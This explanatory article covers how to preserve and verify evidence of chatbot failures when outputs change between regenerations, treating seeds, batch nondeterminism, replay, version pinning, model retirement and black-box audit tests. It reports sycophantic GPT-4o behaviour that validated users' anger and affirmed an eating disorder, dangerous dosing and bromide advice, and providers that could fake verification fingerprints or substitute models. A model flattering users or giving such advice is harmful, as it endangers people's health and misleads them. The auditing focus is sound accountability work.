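# Preserving evidence of AI failures when outputs change on every regeneration

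## What has to be proved when a failure happens only once

Chatbots and other systems built on large language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time someone asks it. This makes a harmful answer hard to document. Engineers check a reported fault in ordinary software by trying to reproduce it, and they doubt the report if they can't. With a language model, the attempt often fails even though the report is true, so auditors, journalists, regulators and courts need other evidence of what the system did.

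In an invented case, a user with toothache asks a chatbot how many 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can safely take at once. The chatbot answers "twenty". The right answer is two, and twenty can destroy the liver. The user asks the same question in a new chat and gets "two", and so does the company that runs the chatbot. Both the user and the company could be accurately reporting what they saw.

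Real models do get such questions wrong, and their answers can change when the question is repeated. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, put 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, to eight models and collected five answers to each. Depending on the model, they approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that break the labelled limits. GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 mg at once, twice a day, because it compared only the daily total with the limit. On average, between one in sixteen and one in five answers, depending on the model, differed from that model's most common verdict on the question. Kousar and colleagues scored only the most common verdict, so their error rates would not count a dangerous approval that appeared once in five tries.

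### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. Each token is generated in two stages, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider ran the model it promised. The model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A sampling procedure then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, favoring likelier tokens. Engineers call this draw sampling, and the number that starts the random-number generator the seed. The chosen token is added to the text, and both stages repeat until the answer ends.

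When a language model picks its next word at random from several candidates, the choice is usually harmless. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and either word serves the reader equally well. But the model picks the same way when one of the candidates is "twenty", and then the random choice can determine whether the sentence is correct.

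How often an unlikely token wins depends on a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. Suppose that "two" scores 10, "twenty" scores 3, and every other token scores too low to matter (the numbers are invented). At a temperature of 1, the odds are e⁷ to 1 in favor of "two", so "twenty" appears about once in 1,100 answers. At 0.7 it appears about once in 22,000, and at 1.5 about once in 107. If a million people asked the question at temperature 1, roughly 900 of them would get "twenty", and nearly all of those would get "two" if they asked again.

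At a temperature of zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Even then, Anthropic warns, identical inputs may produce different outputs, for numerical reasons. Most people can't control the temperature. Chat apps rarely offer the setting, and developers who use an API are losing it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that the model accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is set to "none", and the tutorial site Real Python reports that Anthropic's API rejects any value other than 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

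### Why a correct second answer settles so little

If the user's report is true and the fault appears once in 1,100 answers, the next answer has a 99.9% chance of being right. If the user made the story up and the model never makes this mistake, the chance is 100%. A correct retry is therefore almost no evidence about whether the report is true. Even if the fault affected one in ten answers, a single correct retry would favour the made-up story by only 10 to 9.

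The retry may also differ from the original test. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an explanatory article for clinicians, points out that a small change of wording shifts the probabilities. If the user asks again in the same chat, the model's input now includes the first answer. If the company asks a week later, it may be testing a newer model.

Newer models answer more consistently, though not uniformly. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten answers from each of five models to 270 questions about computer security. The ten answers broadly agreed on 89.6% of questions for Qwen 3, the lowest share, and 97.4% for Llama 4, the highest. In one of the exceptions, Claude 4.7 gave conflicting answers on whether HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, makes a site safe. One answer said that HTTPS guarantees two things and another said that it guarantees only one,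 yet both scored 9 or higher for quality. A reviewer who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that the model had also given a conflicting answer.

### Occurrence, attribution and prevalence

The toothache case raises three questions. Occurrence is whether the answer "twenty" appeared on this user's screen. Attribution is which system produced it, including the model version and the instructions around it. Prevalence is how often the system gives such answers. People tend to argue about all three at once, but evidence that is excellent for one can be worthless for another.

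*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. For three months, after consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre; the normal range ends at 7.3. That measurement proves the poisoning, but the physicians had only the patient's account of the chatbot's part in it. They had no access to the conversation and wrote that they would never know with certainty what output he had received. They could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0.

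The physicians then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes the patient's account more believable because it shows that the system could produce such an answer, but it does not show that he received one or how it was worded. The case report adds that the swap was probably meant for purposes such as cleaning. One reply is also weak evidence of how often the system gives such answers. Later accounts have gradually dropped this uncertainty. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* still noted that the exact wording was unknown, but six months after the case report, *Artificial intelligence in medicine* described a patient who had followed ChatGPT's "medical advice to take bromide supplements".

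Evidence that proves one claim about a failure may not prove another. A tester who collects 50,000 fresh answers to the toothache question can measure how common the failure is, but will learn nothing about what one user saw on one evening. A genuine screen recording proves that the failure happened, but it may show only the name of the app, and it doesn't show whether the failure affected one person or thousands. Some methods of verifying a provider's work have a similar limit. They compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations with those that a trusted copy computes from the same text. Karvonen and colleagues object that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and submit perfect fingerprints. Such a check proves that the text and the calculations match, but not that the model wrote the text.

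It can also be hard to tell which part of a single product caused a failure. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), searched for stills from misleading videos and found false or misleading AI summaries for at least ten clips. One summary placed a crowd on Dover Beach when the footage appears to show Goa. The summaries changed with each search, so the fact-checkers often could not get the same one twice. Google said it had reproduced some of the errors, and it blamed the visual search results that feed the summaries rather than the summaries themselves. Neither side disputed that the false text had appeared, but they differed over which component had caused it, which an outsider has little means of checking.

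### What a complete record would hold

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that investigators need to find the cause of an incident. They have in mind agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser, but most of the list fits an ordinary chatbot. Applied to the toothache case, it looks like this:

| Item | What it could reveal | Can the user see it? |
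|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, with any uploaded files | Whether the user typed 500 mg or 50 mg; twenty tablets of 50 mg would be a correct dose | Yes |
| Hidden instructions (the system prompt) | An order to keep answers short or leave out warnings | No, unless the company publishes them |
| Memory from earlier chats | A stored note that the user treats horses | In part |
| Retrieved documents | A web page with a misprinted dose | In part: often links, rarely the text the model received |
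| Tool results | A dose calculator that returned the wrong figure | In part |
| The model's reasoning text | The step at which "twenty" first appeared | A summary at most |
| Exact model version | An update made that week | Usually only a product name |
| Settings, such as temperature | How much chance an unlikely token had | No |
| Seed | The random draws behind this answer | No, and the company may not have kept it |
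| Time | Which version and instructions were in use | Yes, though the company's clock is more exact |
| Place | Which country's product rules applied | Yes |
| Account type | Whether free users get a smaller model | Yes |

Hidden instructions are among the most important things to record. According to Ezell and colleagues, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users could record every word and still not see the cause. The time and the account matter because companies do not always run the same system for everyone. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served the watermarked model to only some Gemini users when it tested its text watermark. Reasoning text is often unavailable even to paying developers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Haiku 5.5,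 released in October 2026, omits it by default and offers a summary on request. If a pharmacy chain runs the chatbot on a model it rents from an AI developer, each company may hold only part of the record.

Most of what the user cannot see is in logs, if it exists at all. A log is an automatic record of inputs, outputs and events made by the operator's software. Anyone who relies on a log will want to know that nobody has altered it. A hash helps with this because it is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. For example, the widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello".

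*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that uses hashes in this way. For each call to a model, it logs the time and the hashes of the prompt and the response, because providers do not guarantee the same output twice even when the tool sends them a seed. By default it does not store the text itself. This protects privacy, but the hash can confirm the exact wording of a chatbot's answer only if somebody still has a copy, and it cannot be used to recover a lost one. A hash can also show only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, not that the file was authentic to begin with.

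A provenance record is data that identifies which system produced an output. It may be attached to the output, hidden in it or kept by the maker. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a watermark in Claude's text, and supported image files carry a signed note in their metadata. The text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it needs a passage of some length in which the model had real choices to make. Anthropic concedes that detection works poorly on short samples and that factual passages carry less of the pattern. Both limits apply to an output such as "Take twenty tablets". Even a clear detection would show only that Claude was probably involved in the text at some point, because the watermark does not identify a person or a chat.

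### What journalists, auditors, regulators and courts need

A journalist first needs to prove that the failure happened, with evidence that holds up even if the company says it cannot reproduce the answer. One well-documented output can be enough for a story, as long as the story does not suggest that such outputs are common.

Auditors usually want to know how common a failure is, and they may reject evidence that a newspaper would accept. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of published incidents and evaluations involving AI agents, includes an incident only if it has a primary source, meaning a report from the developer, an evaluator, a government body or a regulator. It uses press coverage only for dates and context. Under that rule, even a careful newspaper account of the twenty tablets would not qualify the incident until one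 of those sources published its own report.

A regulator has to know which company and version to act against, and how many people the fault may reach. It also wants to know the cause, because an order to fix the model does little good if the error came from a retrieved web page. A court hearing a poisoned user's claim decides a narrower question. In an ordinary civil case in England or the United States, the claimant must show that, more likely than not, the defendant's system gave this user this answer and the user was harmed by following it. A failure rate of one in 1,100 cannot establish that by itself, though it may be relevant to whether the company should have foreseen the danger.

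## Repeating an output with the same seed

Software usually generates its random numbers by calculation, so the same seed gives the same numbers every time. Somebody who knew the seed behind the toothache answer could therefore hope to make the chatbot write "twenty" again. Engineers call this replay: they run the same model on the same inputs and settings and check whether the recorded output comes back. A replay has five steps:

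1. Recover the whole input, including the system prompt, earlier messages and any retrieved documents.
2. Load the same version of the model, ideally with the same software and the same type of chip.
3. Restore the temperature and the other sampling settings.
4. Start the random-number generator from the original seed.
5. Generate the answer and compare it with the record, token by token.

If a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, anyone with the right hardware and a complete record can carry out all five steps. For ChatGPT or Claude, only the company that runs the model can. An outsider can only send the question again, with whatever settings the company offers.

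### How a seed determines the next word

Sampling software does not have to work out every token's probability before it draws one. Most current programs, including the widely used open-source program vLLM, take a shortcut known as Gumbel-Max, which Karvonen and colleagues set out as an algorithm. The software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the largest total:

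chosen token = the i with the largest sᵢ + T · gᵢ

As before, sᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. The new term, gᵢ, is random noise, which the software computes as g = −ln(−ln u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. Nearly nine in ten values of g lie between −1 and 3, but a value above 7 occurs about once in 1,100 draws. With this noise distribution, the software chooses each token with the probability given by the formula in the previous section.

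Suppose the chatbot is about to name the number of tablets. "Two" scores 10 and "twenty" scores 3, as before, and a third candidate, "one", scores 5. The temperature is 1. The table shows invented noise for two seeds.

| Token | Score | Noise from seed 41 | Total | Noise from seed 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 10 | 0.4 | **10.4** | −0.6 | 9.4 |
| one | 5 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
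| twenty | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | **10.2** |

With these scores, seed 41 gives "two" every time anyone uses it. Seed 42 happens to give "twenty" a very large boost, so every replay with that seed gives the dangerous answer.

The investigator needs the temperature as well as the seed. At a temperature of 0.7, the noise from seed 42 shrinks, the totals become 9.58, 5.63 and 8.04, and the answer is "two". At a temperature of zero, which engineers call greedy sampling, the noise disappears, so the seed makes no difference.

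The software must also give the same noise to the same request. This is hard because a server answers many users at once, and their requests may all use up random numbers. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making models' outputs repeatable, describes how another open-source program, SGLang, computes the noise from a hash of the seed. The same input and seed then always lead to the same choice, whatever else the server is doing.

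### Why the scores change

A seed fixes the noise but not the scores. Each score is calculated from very long sums, and computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

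Real computers keep more digits and make much smaller errors, but they have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI lab Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

Thinking Machines points out that a graphics processor (GPU) gives exactly the same result however often it repeats the same matrix multiplication. A GPU splits its work among many cores, and if they add their results to a shared total as they finish, the order of addition varies by chance. But a language model typically uses no operation of this kind when it computes its scores. Many engineers had blamed such operations for changing the order, and Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a commentary on the post, admits he believed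 this explanation.

Thinking Machines found that the main cause is variation in how many other people are using the service. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is far faster than processing them one at a time. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, use different methods for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each core can compute one request's entire sum. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a sum across several cores and adds up the partial results, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

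The scores behind a user's answer depend very slightly on how busy the server was. For most models, only the size of the batch matters, not what the other users wrote. Karvonen and colleagues note an exception for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many component networks. Each component can take only a limited number of tokens, so the other requests in the batch can affect which components a token passes through. A different type of GPU or a new software version can also change the order in which numbers are added.

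To repeat the original calculation exactly, an investigator would have to recreate the server's traffic at that moment, or at least the batch sizes. The user cannot know these, and a normal chat transcript does not contain them.

### How one token changes the rest

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. In the example with seed 42, "twenty" beat "two" by 0.8, and rounding would rarely close a gap of that size. But suppose two tokens have totals of 9.401 and 9.400. If rounding lowers the first by 0.002, the second wins. The model then computes all its later scores from a different text. Even if the noise stays the same, the software now adds it to different scores, and the two answers diverge.

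Thinking Machines measured how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese open-weight model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. Each answer could run to 1,000 tokens. A temperature of zero adds no random noise, but the model still produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. The 992 split further later, and the most common complete text appeared only 78 times.

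Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded its answers to 350 requests handled one at a time, then sent the requests again at six per second so that the server would batch them. They fixed the length of every answer at 512 tokens. In the 80 cases they plotted, the two versions commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But in most pairs that differed, more differences followed almost immediately after the first.

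A short answer is easier to replay than a long one because fewer choices have to match. If the chatbot replies "Twenty", only one choice has to come out the same. If it explains the dose for 400 tokens before giving the number, any of those tokens may change and alter what follows. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a second party recomputed each choice with the same seed. But they gave the second party the original text up to each point, which prevented a mismatch from affecting later tokens as it can in an ordinary replay. If each token had a 98% chance of matching, independently of the others, a complete 100-token answer would match only about 13% of the time.

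### Making a server repeatable

Thinking Machines solves this problem by rewriting the kernels to add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which it calls making them batch-invariant. The hardest step to rewrite is attention, in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 to keep four groups of cores busy, and use a different number of blocks when the load changes. The new kernels keep the block size fixed instead. With blocks of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always make three full blocks and one of 232. When Thinking Machines repeated the Feynman test with these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

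The new kernels are slower. Thinking Machines timed them on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The ordinary software took 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the ordinary software. The lab said it had not seriously tried to speed them up.

vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach, but Gond and colleagues think it costs too much for general use. In their tests, SGLang's repeatable mode processed between 24% and 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. They also object that everybody in a batch pays for one person's request. With 11 requests running together, the server normally produced 931 tokens per second. When a single one of them needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415.

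The LLM-42 system generates text at full speed and then checks it. Suppose the server has written "Take two tablets with food". LLM-42 recomputes these tokens together in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the check produces "Take two tablets" again but then gives "after" instead of "with", the software keeps "Take two tablets after", discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results that the fast version stored, because their rounding errors could affect later tokens. The user sees only text that has passed the check.

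Because LLM-42 can check only some requests, the 11-request test ran at 911 tokens per second, within 3% of normal speed. The extra work depends on how much text LLM-42 checks at a time. It generated an extra 6.81% of tokens with blocks of 32 tokens and an extra 46.41% with blocks of 256, because one mismatch wastes everything after it in the block. Short blocks are inefficient to check, so LLM-42 checks those from several requests at once.

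These figures all come from Llama 3.1 8B, a tiny model by 2026 standards. The prototype also briefly halts every request during a check, and it cannot reuse stored calculations from earlier turns of a conversation, a common way to reduce computation in long chats.

Timing is a bigger obstacle to preserving evidence than the extra computation. LLM-42 leaves the check off unless the request turns it on, and nobody knows in advance which answer will be harmful. If the server generated the original answer in its normal mode, switching to a repeatable mode afterwards does not recover the original rounding. It may even make the replay look more convincing than it is. If a company runs the toothache question 100 times in repeatable mode with one seed and gets "two" every time, it has carried out only one test.

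### What providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI used to offer developers a seed and a way to detect changes to its systems. When it introduced them, OpenAI (2023) described the "system fingerprint" as an identifier for the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings used to produce an answer. It said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, request and fingerprint all matched. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, was more cautious. A 2024 version of its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warned that variation was "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint matched, and that longer answers were generally less repeatable.

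OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its developer interfaces, still listed both settings in October 2026 but marked them as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop relying on them. OpenAI promises only its "best effort" to repeat an output. It recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, and the 2025 parameter list for that interface in OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams* has no seed. OpenAI's advice is inconsistent, since its *Advanced usage* still recommended the seed and the fingerprint in June 2026 for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs.

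Google accepts a seed for its Gemini models, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also promises only a best effort to repeat the output. It warns that changing the model or temperature can change the response even if the seed stays the same. According to Dejan's *Prompt Engineer’s Guide to Gemini Schemas*, Gemini's answers come with a model version, a response ID and a time. These details help to identify the model, but the model version doesn't identify the batch or the chip.

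The Canadian company Cohere makes the firmest promise. It tells developers that repeated requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that model updates may invalidate the seed.

Anthropic offers the least control. A late-2025 copy of its developer documentation on the software site Tessl doesn't include a seed among the settings for a request to Claude. Developers can't fall back on a temperature of zero with its newer models either.

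All these settings are in the developer interfaces. None of this documentation describes a way to choose or see a seed, or to see a fingerprint, in the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps.

Developers are not much better off unless they chose a seed before the failure, because OpenAI's interface returns an ID, a time and the model's name with each answer, but not the seed. An auditor who expects to need to replay outputs should therefore set a seed on every test request where the provider allows it, and save the seed, all the other settings and any fingerprint with each answer.

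### What a replay can prove

A successful replay is strong evidence about which system wrote a text. If a 300-token answer comes back word for word from the recorded seed and settings, somebody is very unlikely to have made it up or edited it. Engineers can also use the replay to study the failure by removing the system prompt or a retrieved document, running the model again with the same seed, and seeing whether "twenty" disappears. They have to interpret the result carefully, because changing the input can also change the outcome of a near tie.

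Replaying an output with the same seed can show that the system is able to give a dangerous answer, but it is weaker evidence that a particular user received it. Someone could fake a screenshot in which the chatbot says only "Twenty", then look for a seed that produces that answer. If the model gives it once in 1,100 tries, testing 5,000 seeds has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The replay would be genuine, even though the user never received the answer. A replay can prove that the user received it only if the seed comes from a trustworthy record made at the time, such as the company's log. A replay also can't be used to estimate how common the failure is, because it repeats a single draw.

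A failed replay is usually weak evidence that a record was invented. In the Feynman test, the most common text made up only 7.8% of the 1,000 answers. Someone who had honestly saved one of those answers had at most a 7.8% chance of getting the same text on the next run, so a mismatch was almost as likely for an honest record as for an invented one.

Investigators should also check whether the replay repeats the fault, even if the wording differs. If the original answer was "You can take twenty" and the replay gives "Up to twenty is fine", the replay is not an exact copy, but it gives the same dangerous advice.

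A mismatch is strong evidence only if the server was already in a repeatable mode when it wrote the original answer and the investigators have restored the model, input, settings, seed, software and hardware. In that case, something in the record must be wrong. The user may have edited the transcript, but the company may equally have supplied the wrong system prompt or loaded a later version of the model.

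## Keeping the version that failed

Reproducing a chatbot's answer requires the same version of the system, but companies often change a chatbot without changing its name, and the old version may be gone within days.

### What a product name covers

A name such as ChatGPT or Claude covers several parts, and the company can change each one separately:

- the weights, which change when the company trains the model further
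- the hidden instructions (the system prompt)
- the filters, which are separate programs that can block a question or an answer
- the search index, from which the chatbot retrieves web pages
- the user's memory, which grows with every chat
- the serving software, which sends each request to a model and draws the tokens

A change to any of these could make "twenty" appear or disappear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several such changes to GPT-5.2 in early 2026. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the model's reasoning time at two settings and, by mistake, at a third called Extended. It corrected the mistake 25 days later. In the meantime, it also changed the system prompt of the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, to make the model more conversational.

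Even a single transcript can contain replies from two models. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. A user who reopened an old chat to question a dangerous answer would have received a reply from a different model than the one that wrote the answer.

### Moving names and dated versions

Developers can often avoid some of these changes by requesting a fixed version of a model, which engineers call version pinning. The alternative is to request a name that the company reassigns to newer models as they become available. Google, for example, switched "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on January 21, 2026.

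A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed version or can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" was a moving name, and the fixed version had a date at the end. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left out the date, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed version. Even a dated name can be redirected. In May 2025, Google redirected the name of its March 25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a new version released on May 6, so anyone who then tried to repeat a result from the March model got the May model instead.

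The same moving name can also mean different models in different places. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, "opus" selects Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service but Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry. Some models have no fixed version. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, researchers asked for a dated version of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behavior would not change after they published their results.

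Pinning a model version doesn't fix everything that affects its output. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling software. It warns that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. Anthropic was less cautious in its earlier documentation, where *All models* described versions with the same date as "identical across all platforms". If a pinned model no longer answers "twenty", the reason may be a new safety classifier, even though the weights are the same.

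### How OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback removed the evidence

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In one test, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

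OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The table combines OpenAI's account with a status report from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What "GPT-4o" meant in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Until April 24 | The earlier version |
| April 24–25 | The earlier or the new version, depending on the user |
| April 25 to late on April 27 | The new version |
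| Late on April 27 to April 28 | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| April 28–29 | A gradual return to the earlier version, which reached all free users before all paying users |

Someone trying to confirm a Saturday answer on Monday, April 28, could have reached the same faulty weights, but with new instructions OpenAI had written to suppress the fault. On Tuesday, the result could depend on whether the tester had a paid account. Few users had reason to save evidence beforehand, because OpenAI had not announced the update. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness under the same name.

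Outsiders cannot go back to the faulty version. In late 2026, OpenAI still offered developers only two dated text versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024. It had also offered "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name that pointed to different versions over time, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that access to it would end on February 16, 2026.

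OpenAI had good reason to act quickly, and its public admission is strong evidence that the fault existed and was widespread. But no one can use it to confirm what output a particular user received. OpenAI did not say whether it had kept a copy of the withdrawn version.

### When companies retire a model, and who can still use it

Companies also remove models that have no known fault, because running old ones is expensive. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before requests to a model begin to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's service on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in its full model name. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so an investigator may still find a version on their services that Anthropic has retired.

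OpenAI promises developers six months' notice before retiring most models, three months for specialized variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. It doesn't always seem to follow this schedule, since it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, so a model with a dangerous fault could disappear sooner than a harmless one. ChatGPT users can get less notice than developers. OpenAI confirmed on January 29, 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13.

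Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 with 11 days' notice, then redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. An error message would be safer for an investigator, because a redirected request returns a normal-looking answer from the wrong model.

A company can run a retired model again if it has kept the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house. But its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* does not give outsiders a right to use the stored models, and it doesn't mention the system prompts, filters or serving software used with them.

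Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the model remains available to paying users of the Claude app, and to developers on request. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models. OpenAI's deprecation policy doesn't promise to keep weights, though it says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Investigators can keep their own copy of an open-weight model.

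### Detecting a change that nobody announced

An outsider who suspects a change can look for it in the answers. Comparing one old answer with one new answer is little help, since an unchanged model also varies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers instead and calculate whether both could plausibly have come from the same system. The test has four steps:

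1. Collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both systems, with the same settings.
2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and count the characters or tokens that match.
3. Calculate how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. Check how often chance alone would produce a difference this large.

For two sets A and B, the difference is:

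difference = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If the two systems are the same, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so the result should be close to zero.

Suppose the chatbot answers the toothache question with a single word, so the similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In March, nine of ten answers were "two" and one was "one". In June, six were "two" and four were "one". The average similarity is 0.80 within the March set, 0.47 within the June set and 0.58 between them, for a difference of 0.11. To test whether chance could explain this, the investigator randomly splits all 20 answers into two groups of ten, many times over. About 30% of these splits produce a difference at least as large, so the apparent change could easily be chance, and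 the investigator needs more answers or more prompts.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked for ten continuations of each of 25 short Wikipedia passages and accepted a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included watermarks and quantization, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save money. The median detection rate was 77.4%, but the test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantization. When they compared text character by character, the test always detected a swap between models from different families but caught a swap between two sizes of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

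They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

For a closed model such as Claude, nobody outside the company has the weights to compare against. An investigator can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, but only if somebody collected a set before the change. An auditor who collects a set every week can also narrow down when a change happened. The prompts don't always have to relate to the change. Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code and could still detect the difference in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. But a small change to a medical filter might not affect any Wikipedia prompt, so the prompts should include questions like the one that failed.

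The Rank-based Uniformity Test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer per prompt from the suspected service. It is meant for open-weight models, because the tester must run a genuine copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester also generates many answers from this copy, typically 100 according to Karvonen and colleagues. To score an answer, the tester has the copy rank every possible next token from most to least likely, looks up the rank of each token in the answer, and averages the logarithms of those ranks. An answer with many unlikely tokens therefore gets a high score.

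If the service's answer scores higher than 60 of the 100 genuine ones, its percentile is 60. When the service runs the genuine model, the percentiles for many prompts should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If too many of them fall above 90, the service is producing unlikely words more often than the genuine model would. The test reports a mismatch when a service running the genuine model would produce such an uneven spread less than 5% of the time.

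Zhu and colleagues found that, with the same number of requests, their test detected substitutions more reliably than Gao's method in every setting they tried. It also works with ordinary questions, each asked once, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognize the test and send those requests to the genuine model.

Neither test identifies what changed, because a new system prompt and new weights can both make the answers differ. Companies could offer stronger proof if they cooperated. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, which works like a hash and binds the company to one set of weights without revealing them. An auditor then sends ordinary-looking requests and asks the company to prove mathematically that the committed model produced the answers. If the company cheats on 10% of requests and the check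 catches only 1% of the cheating, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of exposing it.

### When the same name hides different behavior

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and many other companies sell access to it. Moonshot compared these vendors' versions with a reference version. Karvonen and colleagues report that some were only 61–72% similar to the reference in how they used tools such as search or a calculator. These statistics are coarse and don't show why the vendors differed. Still, because of these differences, a report of a Kimi K2 failure is incomplete unless it names the vendor.

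Anthropic had a similar problem in its own service in 2025. A bug systematically stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or wrote code with obvious syntax errors.

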